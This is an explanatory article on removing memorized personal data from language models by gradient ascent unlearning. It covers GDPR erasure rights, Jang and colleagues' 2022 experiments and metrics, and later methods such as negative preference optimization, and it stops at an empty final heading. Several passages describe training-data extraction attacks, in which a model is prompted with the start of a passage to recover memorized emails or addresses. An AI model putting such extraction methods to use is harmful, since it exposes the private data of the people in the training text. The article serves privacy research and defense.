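# Knowledge Unlearning: Removing Memorized Private Data from Language Models by Gradient Ascent

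## Memorized personal data and the ways to delete it

Knowledge unlearning makes a trained language model forget chosen passages of its training text. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* as a way to remove personal data, such as names, addresses and phone numbers, without retraining the model. Their technique, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training objective on those passages, so the model becomes less likely to produce them.

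Language models can repeat parts of their training text word for word, and in many countries people have a legal right to demand the deletion of their personal data. A database operator can easily meet such a demand by deleting a row. A language model has no row to delete, because training spreads the influence of each passage over millions or billions of numerical weights.

### How training leads to memorization

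A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in the models that Jang and colleagues studied) as the possible next one. Developers train the model by comparing those probabilities with the token that actually follows. The measure of error is the loss. For a passage of $T$ tokens, $x_1, \dots, x_T$, it is

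$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before position $t$. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. For each weight, the training program works out which small change would lower the loss, and it moves the weight a little in that direction. This procedure is gradient descent, and developers repeat it over the whole training collection.

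The loss is lowest when the model gives every actual next token a probability of 1, which amounts to reciting the training text. Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) note in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* that memorizing every record is the optimal solution by this measure, though it is neither feasible nor desirable, since a useful model has to handle new text. Much of the drop in loss comes from learning grammar and common facts. But no general rule produces a phone number, so a model can predict its digits reliably only by storing them.

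Language models can memorize only a limited amount of data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion weights and estimated their capacity at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, the largest could hold about 675 megabytes, far less than the 825 gigabytes in the Pile, a public training collection used in many of these studies. Most passages therefore leave no verbatim copy in the model. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) lists duplication in the training data among the known causes of memorization, and cites earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences.

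Memorization here means a model's ability to reproduce a passage of its training text word for word, or nearly so. In an extraction attack, someone prompts the model to make it output memorized text, often by giving it the start of a passage. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked OpenAI's GPT-2 this way. They recovered hundreds of training sequences verbatim just by querying the model, and some of the sequences were rare and sensitive, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

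More recently, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with 32 billion weights and a public training collection, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that collection. Given 50 tokens of each passage and choosing the most probable token at every step, the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in 0.74% of cases. On 5,000 comparable passages from after the training cutoff, it did so once, and that passage turned out to be in the training data. The result was less clear for continuations of 10 tokens, where the model matched 7.54% of the training passages but also 1.84% of the unseen text, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was text the model could predict without having seen it.

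Language models can reproduce personal data more often than encyclopedia text. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) checked by hand 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile, then prompted Pythia-6.9B, a 2023 model, with up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The model completed 13.6% of the items exactly, including nearly 20% of the email addresses but only about 3% to 5% of the phone numbers. Even the smallest model they tried, with 160 million weights, completed 2.7%. By Cooper and colleagues' reasoning, part of that 13.6% may be prediction rather than memorization, because an email address is short and a reader can sometimes guess it from the name and employer just before it. The rest is still a lot of addresses, since Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile contains more than 12 million.

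Ordinary use exposes much less. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, searched the outputs of three open models for runs of at least 50 tokens that also occur in the training data. Such runs appeared in under 1% of outputs when the prompts were everyday sentences, and in 9% to 14% when the prompts were copied from the start of training documents. With no prompt, one of the models, OLMo 3 32B, produced them in 41% of outputs, though these were mostly code and coding exercises.

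### Why people ask for deletion

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right to erasure, also called the right to be forgotten. People can demand deletion when an organisation no longer needs their data, when it processed the data unlawfully, or when they withdraw their consent, according to *SoK*, a survey of unlearning by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025). *Hubble* (2025), a study of memorization, cites similar rights in US state laws such as the California Consumer Privacy Act.

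Jang and colleagues' example of the harm is Iruda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Jang and colleagues write that it generated the exact home addresses and bank account numbers of real people, and they call it the first AI system to be sued under the country's Personal Information Protection Act. The best-documented proceeding is the investigation that the Personal Information Protection Commission opened in January 2021 into the developer, Scatter Lab, which had taken KakaoTalk messages from users of two of its other apps. There were 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people, according to Lee (2021), in *South Korean AI chatbot developer fined for illegally collecting personal data*. That April the Commission found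 eight violations and imposed penalties totaling 103.3 million won, about $93,000, according to the Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. One of the violations was using the messages as training data without proper consent.

If a company in that position deletes the messages, its model may still contain personal data. The Irish data protection authority raised the general question with the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities. The EDPB (2024) addressed when and how an AI model can count as anonymous in Opinion 28/2024. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR*, the EDPB's answer was that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and that authorities should judge each one, partly by how likely it is that someone could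 extract the data. Odia Kagan, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, lists erasing the whole dataset or the model itself among the possible remedies for unlawful training, where that is proportionate.

The Board returned to the subject on 7 July 2026 with two sets of draft guidelines. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) restate that anonymous data must not relate to an identified or identifiable person. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which were open for comment until 30 October, suggest safeguards that include deleting or anonymising personal data as soon as possible and limiting memorisation and regurgitation by the model. The National Law Review's commentary on the web scraping draft, *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), finds it unusually candid in accepting that developers cannot easily make a model unlearn today.

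### The remedies available in 2022

The most obvious precaution is to clean the training data. Scrubbing software tags names, addresses and similar items and replaces each with a placeholder, but it misses some. Lukas and colleagues cite a modern tagger that found 97% of names in clinical records but only 80% of care unit numbers. Private information also often has no fixed format. For example, a description of someone's appearance can identify them, but no publicly available tagger at the time would have marked it. Jang and colleagues point out that filters on a model's outputs have the same problem, because they also have to detect private information.

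Deduplication reduces repetition in the training data. When two documents share a long enough string, the developer removes it from one of them, which makes the model less likely to memorize it. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (Saha and Sinha, 2025) notes that near-duplicates are harder to find than exact ones. Deduplication also leaves one copy in place, so it lowers the general risk but does not fulfil anyone's request for deletion.

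Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor, plus a small allowance. For two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes $O$, the condition is

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

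where $M$ is the training procedure. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. In practice developers cap the influence of each example on every update and add random noise. The noise costs accuracy, and Jang and colleagues describe training large models from scratch this way as expensive and slow to converge.

The differential privacy guarantee also limits only what the model reveals about any one record, and the same fact about a person may appear in many records. If a dozen colleagues mention one woman's cancer diagnosis in their emails, differential privacy can hide whether any particular colleague's email was in the data and still let the model reveal the diagnosis. When Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on a smaller collection) with differential privacy applied to single sentences, the model still leaked about 3% of the personal items.

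All of these measures take effect before or during training, so a developer has to retrain the model for every deletion request that arrives after release. Jang and colleagues consider this impractical for large models, which was their main reason for seeking an alternative.

Changing how the model produces its output avoids retraining. In differentially private decoding, which Majmudar and colleagues proposed in 2022, the developer mixes the model's next-token probabilities with a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary. A setting $\lambda$ controls the mixture. At 1 the model generates text as usual, and at 0 it picks tokens at random. Mixing strongly affects long memorized passages because the small reductions in each token's probability multiply. If it lowers the probability of each correct token from 0.99 to 0.9, the chance of producing 50 of them in a row drops from about 60%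 to about 0.5%. But mixing also disturbs everything else the model writes. It leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of them can switch the protection off. This is a serious gap for models that developers publish for download, as many did in 2022 and still do.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Machine unlearning targets the model itself. The passages it should unlearn are called the forget set. The retain set is text whose knowledge the model should keep, and some methods train on it during unlearning. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the forget set. Approximate unlearning instead changes the trained model so that it behaves as if the forget set had been left out. Ren and colleagues formalize the goal as finding an achievable distribution $p_u$ that minimizes the distance $D(p_u, p^*)$, where $p^*$ is the output distribution of the retrained model.

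Some methods reduce the retraining needed for exact unlearning. One, SISA, splits the training data into parts and saves intermediate copies of the model, so that after a deletion request the developer can restart training from a copy that wasn't trained on the deleted data. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, credit these methods with verifiable guarantees, but the developer must plan for them from the start.

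Approximate unlearning works on finished models, but its success is hard to verify. Retraining a large language model without the deleted data, to provide a standard for comparison, is usually too expensive, and outside auditors often have no access to the training data. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as extraction attacks and membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given passage was in its training data. An unusually low loss on a passage, for example, suggests that it was. After successful unlearning, the forget set should look like text the model never trained on. Barmina and colleagues caution that researchers still dispute how reliable membership inference is for large language models, so a failed attack is weak evidence of deletion.

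Before 2022, work on unlearning in deep neural networks dealt mostly with image classifiers. A typical task was to make a classifier forget a whole class, such as cats or ships, until its accuracy on those pictures was no better than chance. Some of this work already used gradient ascent, and Ren and colleagues trace the method's use in language models back to it. Text poses a different problem because a language model chooses among some 50,000 tokens at every position in a passage, while an image classifier chooses once among perhaps tens of classes.

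Unlearning a text also shouldn't reduce a model's predictions on it to chance. A language model can predict much of any sentence it has never processed, as the 10-token matches on unseen Wikipedia text show, so a model that guessed at random on a deleted passage would have lost some of its English along with the private data. Jang and colleagues, who describe their work as the first to unlearn specific token sequences in a language model, therefore had to decide how predictable a forgotten passage may remain.

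## How gradient ascent unlearning works and what the 2022 experiments found

Jang and colleagues count a passage as forgotten when the model predicts it no better than an average passage it has never seen. Their method raises the model's loss on the forget set until the model reaches that point.

### The procedure

The developer starts with the exact text of the forget set, runs the model over it to compute the usual training loss $L$, and moves every weight in the direction that raises it:

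$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_k)$$

Here $k$ counts the updates, $\nabla_\theta L$ is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With a minus sign instead, this would be gradient descent. Each update lowers the probabilities the model gives to the actual next tokens and raises those of other tokens. The loss has no upper limit, so the procedure needs a stopping rule. After an update, the developer measures how much of the text the model can still reproduce, and either stops or makes another update.

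Jang and colleagues put the whole forget set into every update, so one pass over it (an epoch) is one update. Smaller batches, which mean more updates per pass, harmed the model's general abilities. Their published code stops with an error if the batch and the forget set differ in size. They chose a learning rate of 0.00005. Higher rates made the model forget faster but damaged it substantially, and with lower rates it didn't reach the stopping point within ten epochs.

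### Measuring what the model still remembers

The stopping rule uses two measures. Extraction likelihood (EL) simulates extraction attacks of varying strength. The tester prompts the model with the first token of the passage, then with the first two, and so on. Each time the model writes a continuation, always choosing the most probable token. EL is the average share of $n$-token strings in these continuations that also occur in the true continuation:

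$$\mathrm{EL}_n(x) = \frac{1}{T-n}\sum_{t=1}^{T-n} \mathrm{OVERLAP}_n\big(f_\theta(x_{\le t}),\; x_{>t}\big)$$

$$\mathrm{OVERLAP}_n(a,b) = \frac{\text{number of } n\text{-token strings in } a \text{ that also occur in } b}{\text{number of } n\text{-token strings in } a}$$

where $T$ is the length of the passage and $f_\theta(x_{\le t})$ is the model's continuation of its first $t$ tokens. (Jang and colleagues' own indexing begins with an empty prompt. The version here begins with one token, which a model needs to start from.)

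Memorization accuracy (MA), a measure from earlier work by Kushal Tirumala and colleagues, is the share of tokens that the model ranks first when given the true text before them:

$$\mathrm{MA}(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_v \, p_\theta(v \mid x_{\le t}) = x_{t+1}\Big]$$

Suppose a model has memorized most of the invented passage "Call Ann Lee at 555 0142", and count each word or number as one token. With $n = 2$ there are four prompts:

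| Prompt | Model's continuation | True continuation | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | us today at 555 0199 | Ann Lee at 555 0142 | 1 of 4 |
| Call Ann | Smith at 555 0142 | Lee at 555 0142 | 2 of 3 |
| Call Ann Lee | at 555 0142 | at 555 0142 | 2 of 2 |
| Call Ann Lee at | 555 0142 | 555 0142 | 1 of 1 |

The average of 1/4, 2/3, 1 and 1 gives an EL of about 73%. For MA, the model makes five predictions and misses only "Ann" and "Lee", so it scores 60%. After unlearning, the model might still predict "at" after "Call Ann Lee" but miss everything else, which would make its EL 0% and its MA 20%. MA rarely falls to zero, because a model can guess many single tokens from grammar alone.

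Jang and colleagues set $n$ to 10 because they count ten correct tokens in a row as a successful extraction. They then measured both quantities on 10,000 passages from the Pile's validation set, which the models had not trained on, and used the averages as forgetting thresholds. A passage counts as forgotten when its EL and MA are both at or below their thresholds, which are 5.53% for EL and 34.02% for MA in the largest model tested. When unlearning several passages together, they compared the group's average EL and MA with these thresholds.

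In practice, MA usually determined when unlearning stopped. In the main experiments, EL ended far below its threshold, at 1% to 2%, while MA ended only about three points below its own. This probably explains why the choice of $n$ hardly mattered. With $n$ set to 5, 10, 20 and 40, the middle-sized model's average score on general tasks after unlearning stayed between 49.85% and 49.93%.

### The main experiment

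The experiments used three versions of GPT-Neo, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights, all trained on the Pile. The forget sets came from Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022), a contest for extraction attacks with 15,000 practice passages from the Pile. Each passage is 200 tokens long, including its context. Google Research chose passages that GPT-Neo 1.3B could complete exactly from a prompt of some length, so they are among the texts that model memorized most strongly.

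Few of the examples that Jang and colleagues print contain private information. The examples include a publisher's office addresses, a software licence and a newspaper website's cookie notice, which many web pages repeat. The experiments are therefore better evidence about unlearning heavily duplicated text than about unlearning a phone number that occurs once or twice.

Jang and colleagues made each model forget 32 randomly chosen passages at once, and did this for five different random draws. They measured model utility on nine classification tasks, in which the model mostly chooses between given answers to questions about language, common sense or science, and on four dialogue tasks, which score the overlap between the model's reply and a human one (F1, from 0 to 100). The table gives averages over the five draws, before and after unlearning. The perplexity column shows how uncertain the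 model is about ordinary text from the Pile. A perplexity of 18 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

| Weights | EL (%) | MA (%) | Classification (%) | Dialogue F1 | Perplexity | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 30.9 → 1.0 | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.8 → 578 | 17.2 |
| 1.3B | 67.6 → 1.9 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 11.5 → 15.8 | 13.8 |
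| 2.7B | 70.4 → 1.6 | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.4 → 17.9 | 10.8 |

The largest model forgot the passages in about 11 updates and lost less than half a point on either kind of task. The smallest needed more updates and performed very poorly on dialogue afterwards. Jang and colleagues concluded that larger models are better at unlearning.

The classification average is a fairly insensitive measure of damage, though, because some scores were already near chance and had little room to fall. Before unlearning, GPT-Neo 2.7B scored 21.4% on MathQA, where guessing among five options would give 20%, and 25.4% on ARC-Challenge, where most questions have four options. Dialogue scores and perplexity were more sensitive. The 1.3B model lost a quarter of its dialogue score while its classification average hardly changed.

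Perplexity rose at every model size. Jang and colleagues believe that gradient ascent spreads the model's probabilities more evenly over the vocabulary without much changing which token comes first. Such a model would still pick the right answers but with less confidence. This fits the 2.7B model, whose perplexity rose by 72% while its task scores held. It can't be the whole explanation for the smallest model, because its replies and its answers both got worse.

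In the paper's sample outputs, unlearning replaced real details with false ones. Given the first 100 tokens of a list of Enron employees' email addresses, the 1.3B model completed the list almost perfectly before unlearning. Afterwards it broke off into a garbled address. For a blogger's biography, the unlearned model reproduced part of a list of publications and then switched to a British singer's recent singles.

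### Comparison with other remedies

Jang and colleagues used OPT, a family of models from Meta in the same three sizes, to represent deduplication. At 2.7 billion weights, OPT had an EL of 25.6% on the same passages, compared with 70.4% for GPT-Neo. After only 5.4 epochs of gradient ascent, GPT-Neo scored below OPT on both measures, and it performed no worse than before on classification and slightly better on dialogue.

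Jang and colleagues used OPT because the developers of an actual deduplicated model had not released theirs, but it is an imperfect substitute. Its training data combined part of a deduplicated Pile with other collections, and some of the same researchers later noted that it did not explicitly include the Pile's GitHub code. OPT may therefore fail to reproduce some passages because it was never trained on them. The test passages also exaggerate the gap between OPT and GPT-Neo, since Google Research picked them for being extractable from GPT-Neo.

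The other baseline was differentially private decoding. Jang and colleagues lowered $\lambda$, the share of the model's probabilities in the mixture, until the output met the forgetting threshold. EL fell to zero, but the 2.7B model's dialogue score dropped from 11.5 to 6.9, compared with 11.1 after gradient ascent. They could not test the method on classification, where the model only compares the probabilities of given answers.

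*DP-Fusion* (2025) found the same conflict between privacy and quality when it applied this kind of decoding to 100 documents from the European Court of Human Rights. At $\lambda = 0.9$, perplexity was low, at 4.0, but an inference attack based on the loss succeeded 66% of the time. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the attack's success rate fell to 16%, but perplexity rose to 14.2.

### The cost in computation

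Gradient ascent's greatest advantage is its price. A common estimate for training is six arithmetic operations per weight for every token processed. Unlearning 32 passages of 200 tokens over 10.8 epochs in the 2.7B model therefore takes

$$6 \times (32 \times 200 \times 10.8) \times 2.7 \times 10^9 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{15}$$

operations. Jang and colleagues put the original training of OPT 2.7B at $4.9 \times 10^{21}$, about 4.3 million times as much. (They quote a ratio of 3.5 million, which matches their figures for the 1.3B models.) In the version that they presented at the ACL conference in July 2023, Jang and colleagues also express the costs in days on one A100, a data-centre chip. They estimate 900 days for retraining on cleaned data and 0.001 days, or about a minute and a half, for unlearning.

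These figures leave out the computation needed for checking. To compute EL for one 200-token passage, the model generates 190 continuations, up to about 20,000 tokens in total. At two operations per weight for each generated token, one check of 32 passages takes up to $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ operations, three times as many as the whole unlearning run. Checking after every update would multiply the total computation by about 35, but unlearning would still take less than 1/100,000 of the computation needed for retraining.

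### How many passages, and which ones

Unlearning 128 passages at once badly damaged models of every size. The 2.7B model's average accuracy on classification tasks fell from 52.3% to about 44%, averaged over five draws of passages. In the worst draw, it fell to 34.8%, and accuracy on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 62.2% to 0.4%.

Jang and colleagues then split the same 128 passages into four batches of 32 and unlearned each batch to the forgetting threshold before starting the next. This caused almost no loss in performance. Earlier batches stayed forgotten, and later ones took only one or two epochs to unlearn. The researchers suspect that the passages resemble one another, so unlearning some partly unlearns the rest. The number of updates doesn't explain the difference between unlearning in batches and all at once, at least for the 1.3B model, which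 needed only 6 to 9 updates to forget 128 passages at once but 13 to 15 to forget 32.

The 2022 researchers inferred that a developer could keep applying gradient ascent as removal requests come in. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025) credit them with this sequential approach in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, and add that the winner of a 2025 unlearning competition extended it by simultaneously training on data the model should retain.

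Four similar batches are a weak test of a long stream of requests, and later results are much less encouraging. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, applied gradient ascent to Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. A single request did little harm, but after 25 in sequence the model's accuracy had fallen rapidly on both the forget set and the retain set. Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to overlap between requests, which repeatedly lowers the probabilities of the same common tokens. If so, the similarity that made the later batches easy in 2022 is harmful over a longer series.

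Newer methods have the same difficulty. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a model unlearned with SimNPO lost 37% of the knowledge it was meant to keep over four consecutive requests to forget news text. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes sequential unlearning as harder than unlearning everything at once, because errors too small to matter in one round can add up.

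The results also depended on the kind of text. Jang and colleagues took eight passages at a time from each of eight parts of the Pile and ran ten epochs of unlearning on the 1.3B model. Unlearning Enron emails reduced the classification average by only 0.4 points, while unlearning the background sections of patents reduced it by 4.5. Court documents were the hardest to forget, with an average EL of 12.1% at the end, still above the threshold. The researchers suggest that unlearning structured text, such as lists of addresses or code, does less damage than unlearning ordinary prose. That would suit privacy requests, since contact details are often structured. But the results varied a lot with the eight passages chosen. After unlearning patent text, the classification average ranged from 38.8% to 48.4%.

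### Unexpected improvements

Jang and colleagues report that unlearning raised Lambada scores by 8.0, 10.1 and 7.9 points for the three model sizes, but these are the best of 25 runs per size, with forget sets of 1 to 128 passages. Scores fell sharply in other runs, and the smallest model dropped from 37.6% to 2.6% in one run with 32 passages. At that forget-set size, the five-run average rose by about 5 and 2 points for the two larger models. The 1.3B run with the largest gain also lowered the model's dialogue score from 11.5 to 5.8.

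Several of the same researchers followed this up in *Gradient Ascent Post-training Enhances Language Model Generalization* (Yoon, Jang and colleagues, 2023), which used gradient ascent purely to improve models. They ran 300 trials on each of three OPT models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights. Each trial used one random 200-token passage and at most 15 updates, since more updates usually made the model worse.

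Dialogue scores improved at all three model sizes. The median score of the model with 2.7 billion weights rose from 13.5 to 14.1, close to the 14.5 of an unmodified model with 6.7 billion. Human judges compared 100 pairs of replies and found the modified model's reply more coherent in 43% of comparisons and the original model's in 17%. Classification scores barely changed, with medians moving from 50.6% to 50.9% at 1.3 billion weights and from 51.8% to 51.7% at 2.7 billion.

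Even those flat medians are somewhat inflated, because Yoon and colleagues reported each trial at its best epoch, chosen on the same validation data. The dialogue result is better supported, because it held up on separate test data for the best models. The most reliable gains came from unlearning GitHub code, the text least familiar to OPT. The model had little of it to forget, so the benefit probably didn't come from removing memorized passages.

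### Limitations that Jang and colleagues stated

Jang and colleagues say their method gives an empirical privacy guarantee when the developer knows in advance which data is vulnerable. It provides no mathematical bound, as differential privacy does, and it requires the exact text of that data. They acknowledge that the forgetting threshold depends on which unseen passages the tester averages over. They also call changing the prompt length a naive way to vary the strength of an attack, and expect real attackers to use more complicated methods.

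The researchers could not compare gradient ascent with differentially private training, because nobody had released a language model pretrained that way and training one would have taken thousands of GPU hours. They also cited work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on image models, which suggests that unlearning one person's data can weaken the privacy of others, but left open whether the same happens in language models.

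## Why gradient ascent damages models and how later methods changed it

Without a stopping rule, gradient ascent damages the model because its updates get stronger as the model forgets. Most later methods keep the basic idea but change how strong the updates are, which tokens they apply to, or when they stop.

### What one update does to the probabilities

A language model first computes a score, or logit, $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

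$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If $x$ is the true next token, the loss at that position is $-\log p_x$, and its slope with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_x)}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} -(1-p_x) & \text{if } v = x \\ \;\;\,p_v & \text{if } v \neq x \end{cases}$$

Gradient ascent follows this slope upward. It lowers the true token's score in proportion to $1-p_x$ and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. The table shows two such steps for a vocabulary of three tokens, with a step of size 1 applied directly to the scores. (In a real model, an update changes the weights, which change the scores indirectly.)

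| | True token | Runner-up | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in unlearning: probability | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Change in score | −0.10 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.884 | 0.094 | 0.022 |
| Late in unlearning: probability | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Change in score | −0.99 | +0.79 | +0.20 |
| Probability afterwards | 0.002 | 0.875 | 0.123 |

The push on the true token is ten times as strong when the model has almost forgotten it. During gradient ascent, the token's probability $p_x$ approaches 0 and the push approaches its maximum. The loss has no upper limit, so nothing in it stops the push. Ordinary training uses the same formula with the signs reversed, but its push fades as $p_x$ approaches 1.

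In the late step, the third token's score rises, but its probability falls from 0.20 to 0.12 because the runner-up's score rises more. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it gets stronger as the target's probability falls. If ascent continues for long, the model gives one wrong token a very high probability, so Jang and colleagues' suggestion that ascent spreads probability more evenly fits only the early step.

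The damage reaches other text because the same weights produce the scores for everything the model writes.

### Collapse on TOFU

Jang and colleagues limited the damage by stopping at the forgetting threshold, on average after 11 to 17 updates in their main experiment. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran gradient ascent for longer, using TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues published the same year. TOFU contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, all written by GPT-4. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all the authors and then tries to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Exact unlearning takes little compute here because it only requires fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on the remaining authors.

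TOFU therefore allows a direct comparison between the unlearned model and the retrained model. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test for differences between the two models' outputs on the forget set. Zhang and colleagues count a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Model utility combines scores on the remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

When Zhang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat to forget 5% of the authors over ten epochs (about 60 updates), its utility quickly dropped to zero and it produced gibberish. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell too. When the model was trained to forget 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth update and then declined steeply. At 5% and 10%, forget quality never reached 0.05.

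Forget quality can fall again because the unlearned model overshoots, assigning the true answers a much lower probability than a model retrained without them would. This is also a privacy problem, since an unnaturally high loss on a passage can reveal that it was deleted. A developer would have to stop after the model forgets the data but before it overshoots, and Zhang and colleagues found no discernible pattern in the right stopping time. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) found no usable stopping point. Qwen-7B still gave about 87% of the planted strings it was supposed to forget at the smallest unlearning budget tested, and it failed all 360 test questions at the next budget, which was four times as large.

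### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues adapted their remedy from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the one people preferred. Negative preference optimization (NPO) drops the preferred answer and treats each forget-set passage as a rejected one. Let $r$ be the probability that the model now gives to the whole sequence, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss for one sequence is

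$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive setting. This loss cannot fall below zero, so minimizing it has a limit. Its gradient is the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

At the start $r = 1$ and $w = 1$, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. Take an answer of 20 tokens, each with an initial probability of 0.90, and set $\beta$ to 0.1:

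| Probability of each token | $r$ | Weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.45 | about $10^{-6}$ | 0.40 |
| 0.225 | about $10^{-12}$ | 0.12 |
| 0.1125 | about $10^{-18}$ | 0.03 |

The ratio for a whole sequence shrinks very fast, so $\beta$ has to be small. With $\beta = 1$, the weight in the second row would already be about two millionths, and unlearning would practically stop there. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

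Zhang and colleagues proved that, for logistic regression with nearly uncorrelated forget examples, gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number, so the model still drifts but more slowly. On TOFU, NPO combined with training on a retain set was the only method tested that forgot 10% of the authors with a forget quality above 0.05 and kept most of the model's utility. With more weight on the retain set, its forget quality also exceeded 0.05 when forgetting 90%.

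NPO is less safe when used on its own. When Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) ran it for ten epochs on the 5% task in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) groups NPO with gradient ascent as a cause of uncontrolled optimization.

### Training on a retain set

A developer can also offset the damage by training on text the model should keep. Yao and colleagues did this in 2023. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, their loss combines gradient ascent on the forget set, ordinary training on uninformative substitute answers, and a penalty if the model's predictions on a retain set drift away from the original model's. A simpler version, gradient difference, adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set:

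$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain set. Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find that adding retain-set training to NPO also improved forgetting, up to a point. They suspect that the added training preserves the usual form of an answer, so the model gives a fluent reply with the wrong facts, as a retrained model would.

This remedy assumes that the retain set represents what the developer wants to protect. Such a set is easy to find in TOFU, because the other invented authors come in the same format. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) say in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* that identifying suitable retain data is often infeasible in practice.

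The two parts of the loss can also pull the same weights in opposite directions. Ren and colleagues describe several countermeasures, such as scaling both gradients to equal length or freezing the weights that matter most for general ability. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) takes smaller steps on the forget set than on the retain set. The forgetting term still has no limit in any of these versions.

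### Sparing the harmless words

Plain gradient ascent treats every token in a passage the same way. In an example from Ren and colleagues, unlearning the sentence "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988" also lowers the probability of "The author of" and "was born in", which the model needs elsewhere. In *Fine-grained Pluggable Gradient Ascent for Knowledge Unlearning in Language Models*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore compute the ascent gradient only for sensitive tokens, and they report that this preserves general ability better.

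The method requires identifying those tokens, so it shares the weakness of scrubbing software. Zhou and colleagues either asked GPT-4 to mark the unwanted words or masked each word in turn and had a small language model, DistilBERT, guess it. They treated the words DistilBERT guessed correctly as general and the rest as unwanted. This avoids relying on a fixed list of private formats, but it would miss a name that is easy to guess from context.

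When Zhou and colleagues restricted NPO to the words that GPT-4 had marked, utility still fell by 74%. The loss on the unmarked words rose even though no update targeted them, as one would expect when the same weights predict both. Adding ordinary training on the unmarked words made utility decline much more slowly. They also replaced the NPO term with one that acts on the unwanted token's score instead of its probability, because a model can lower a token's probability by raising the scores of unrelated tokens.

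### The inverted hinge loss and other bounded objectives

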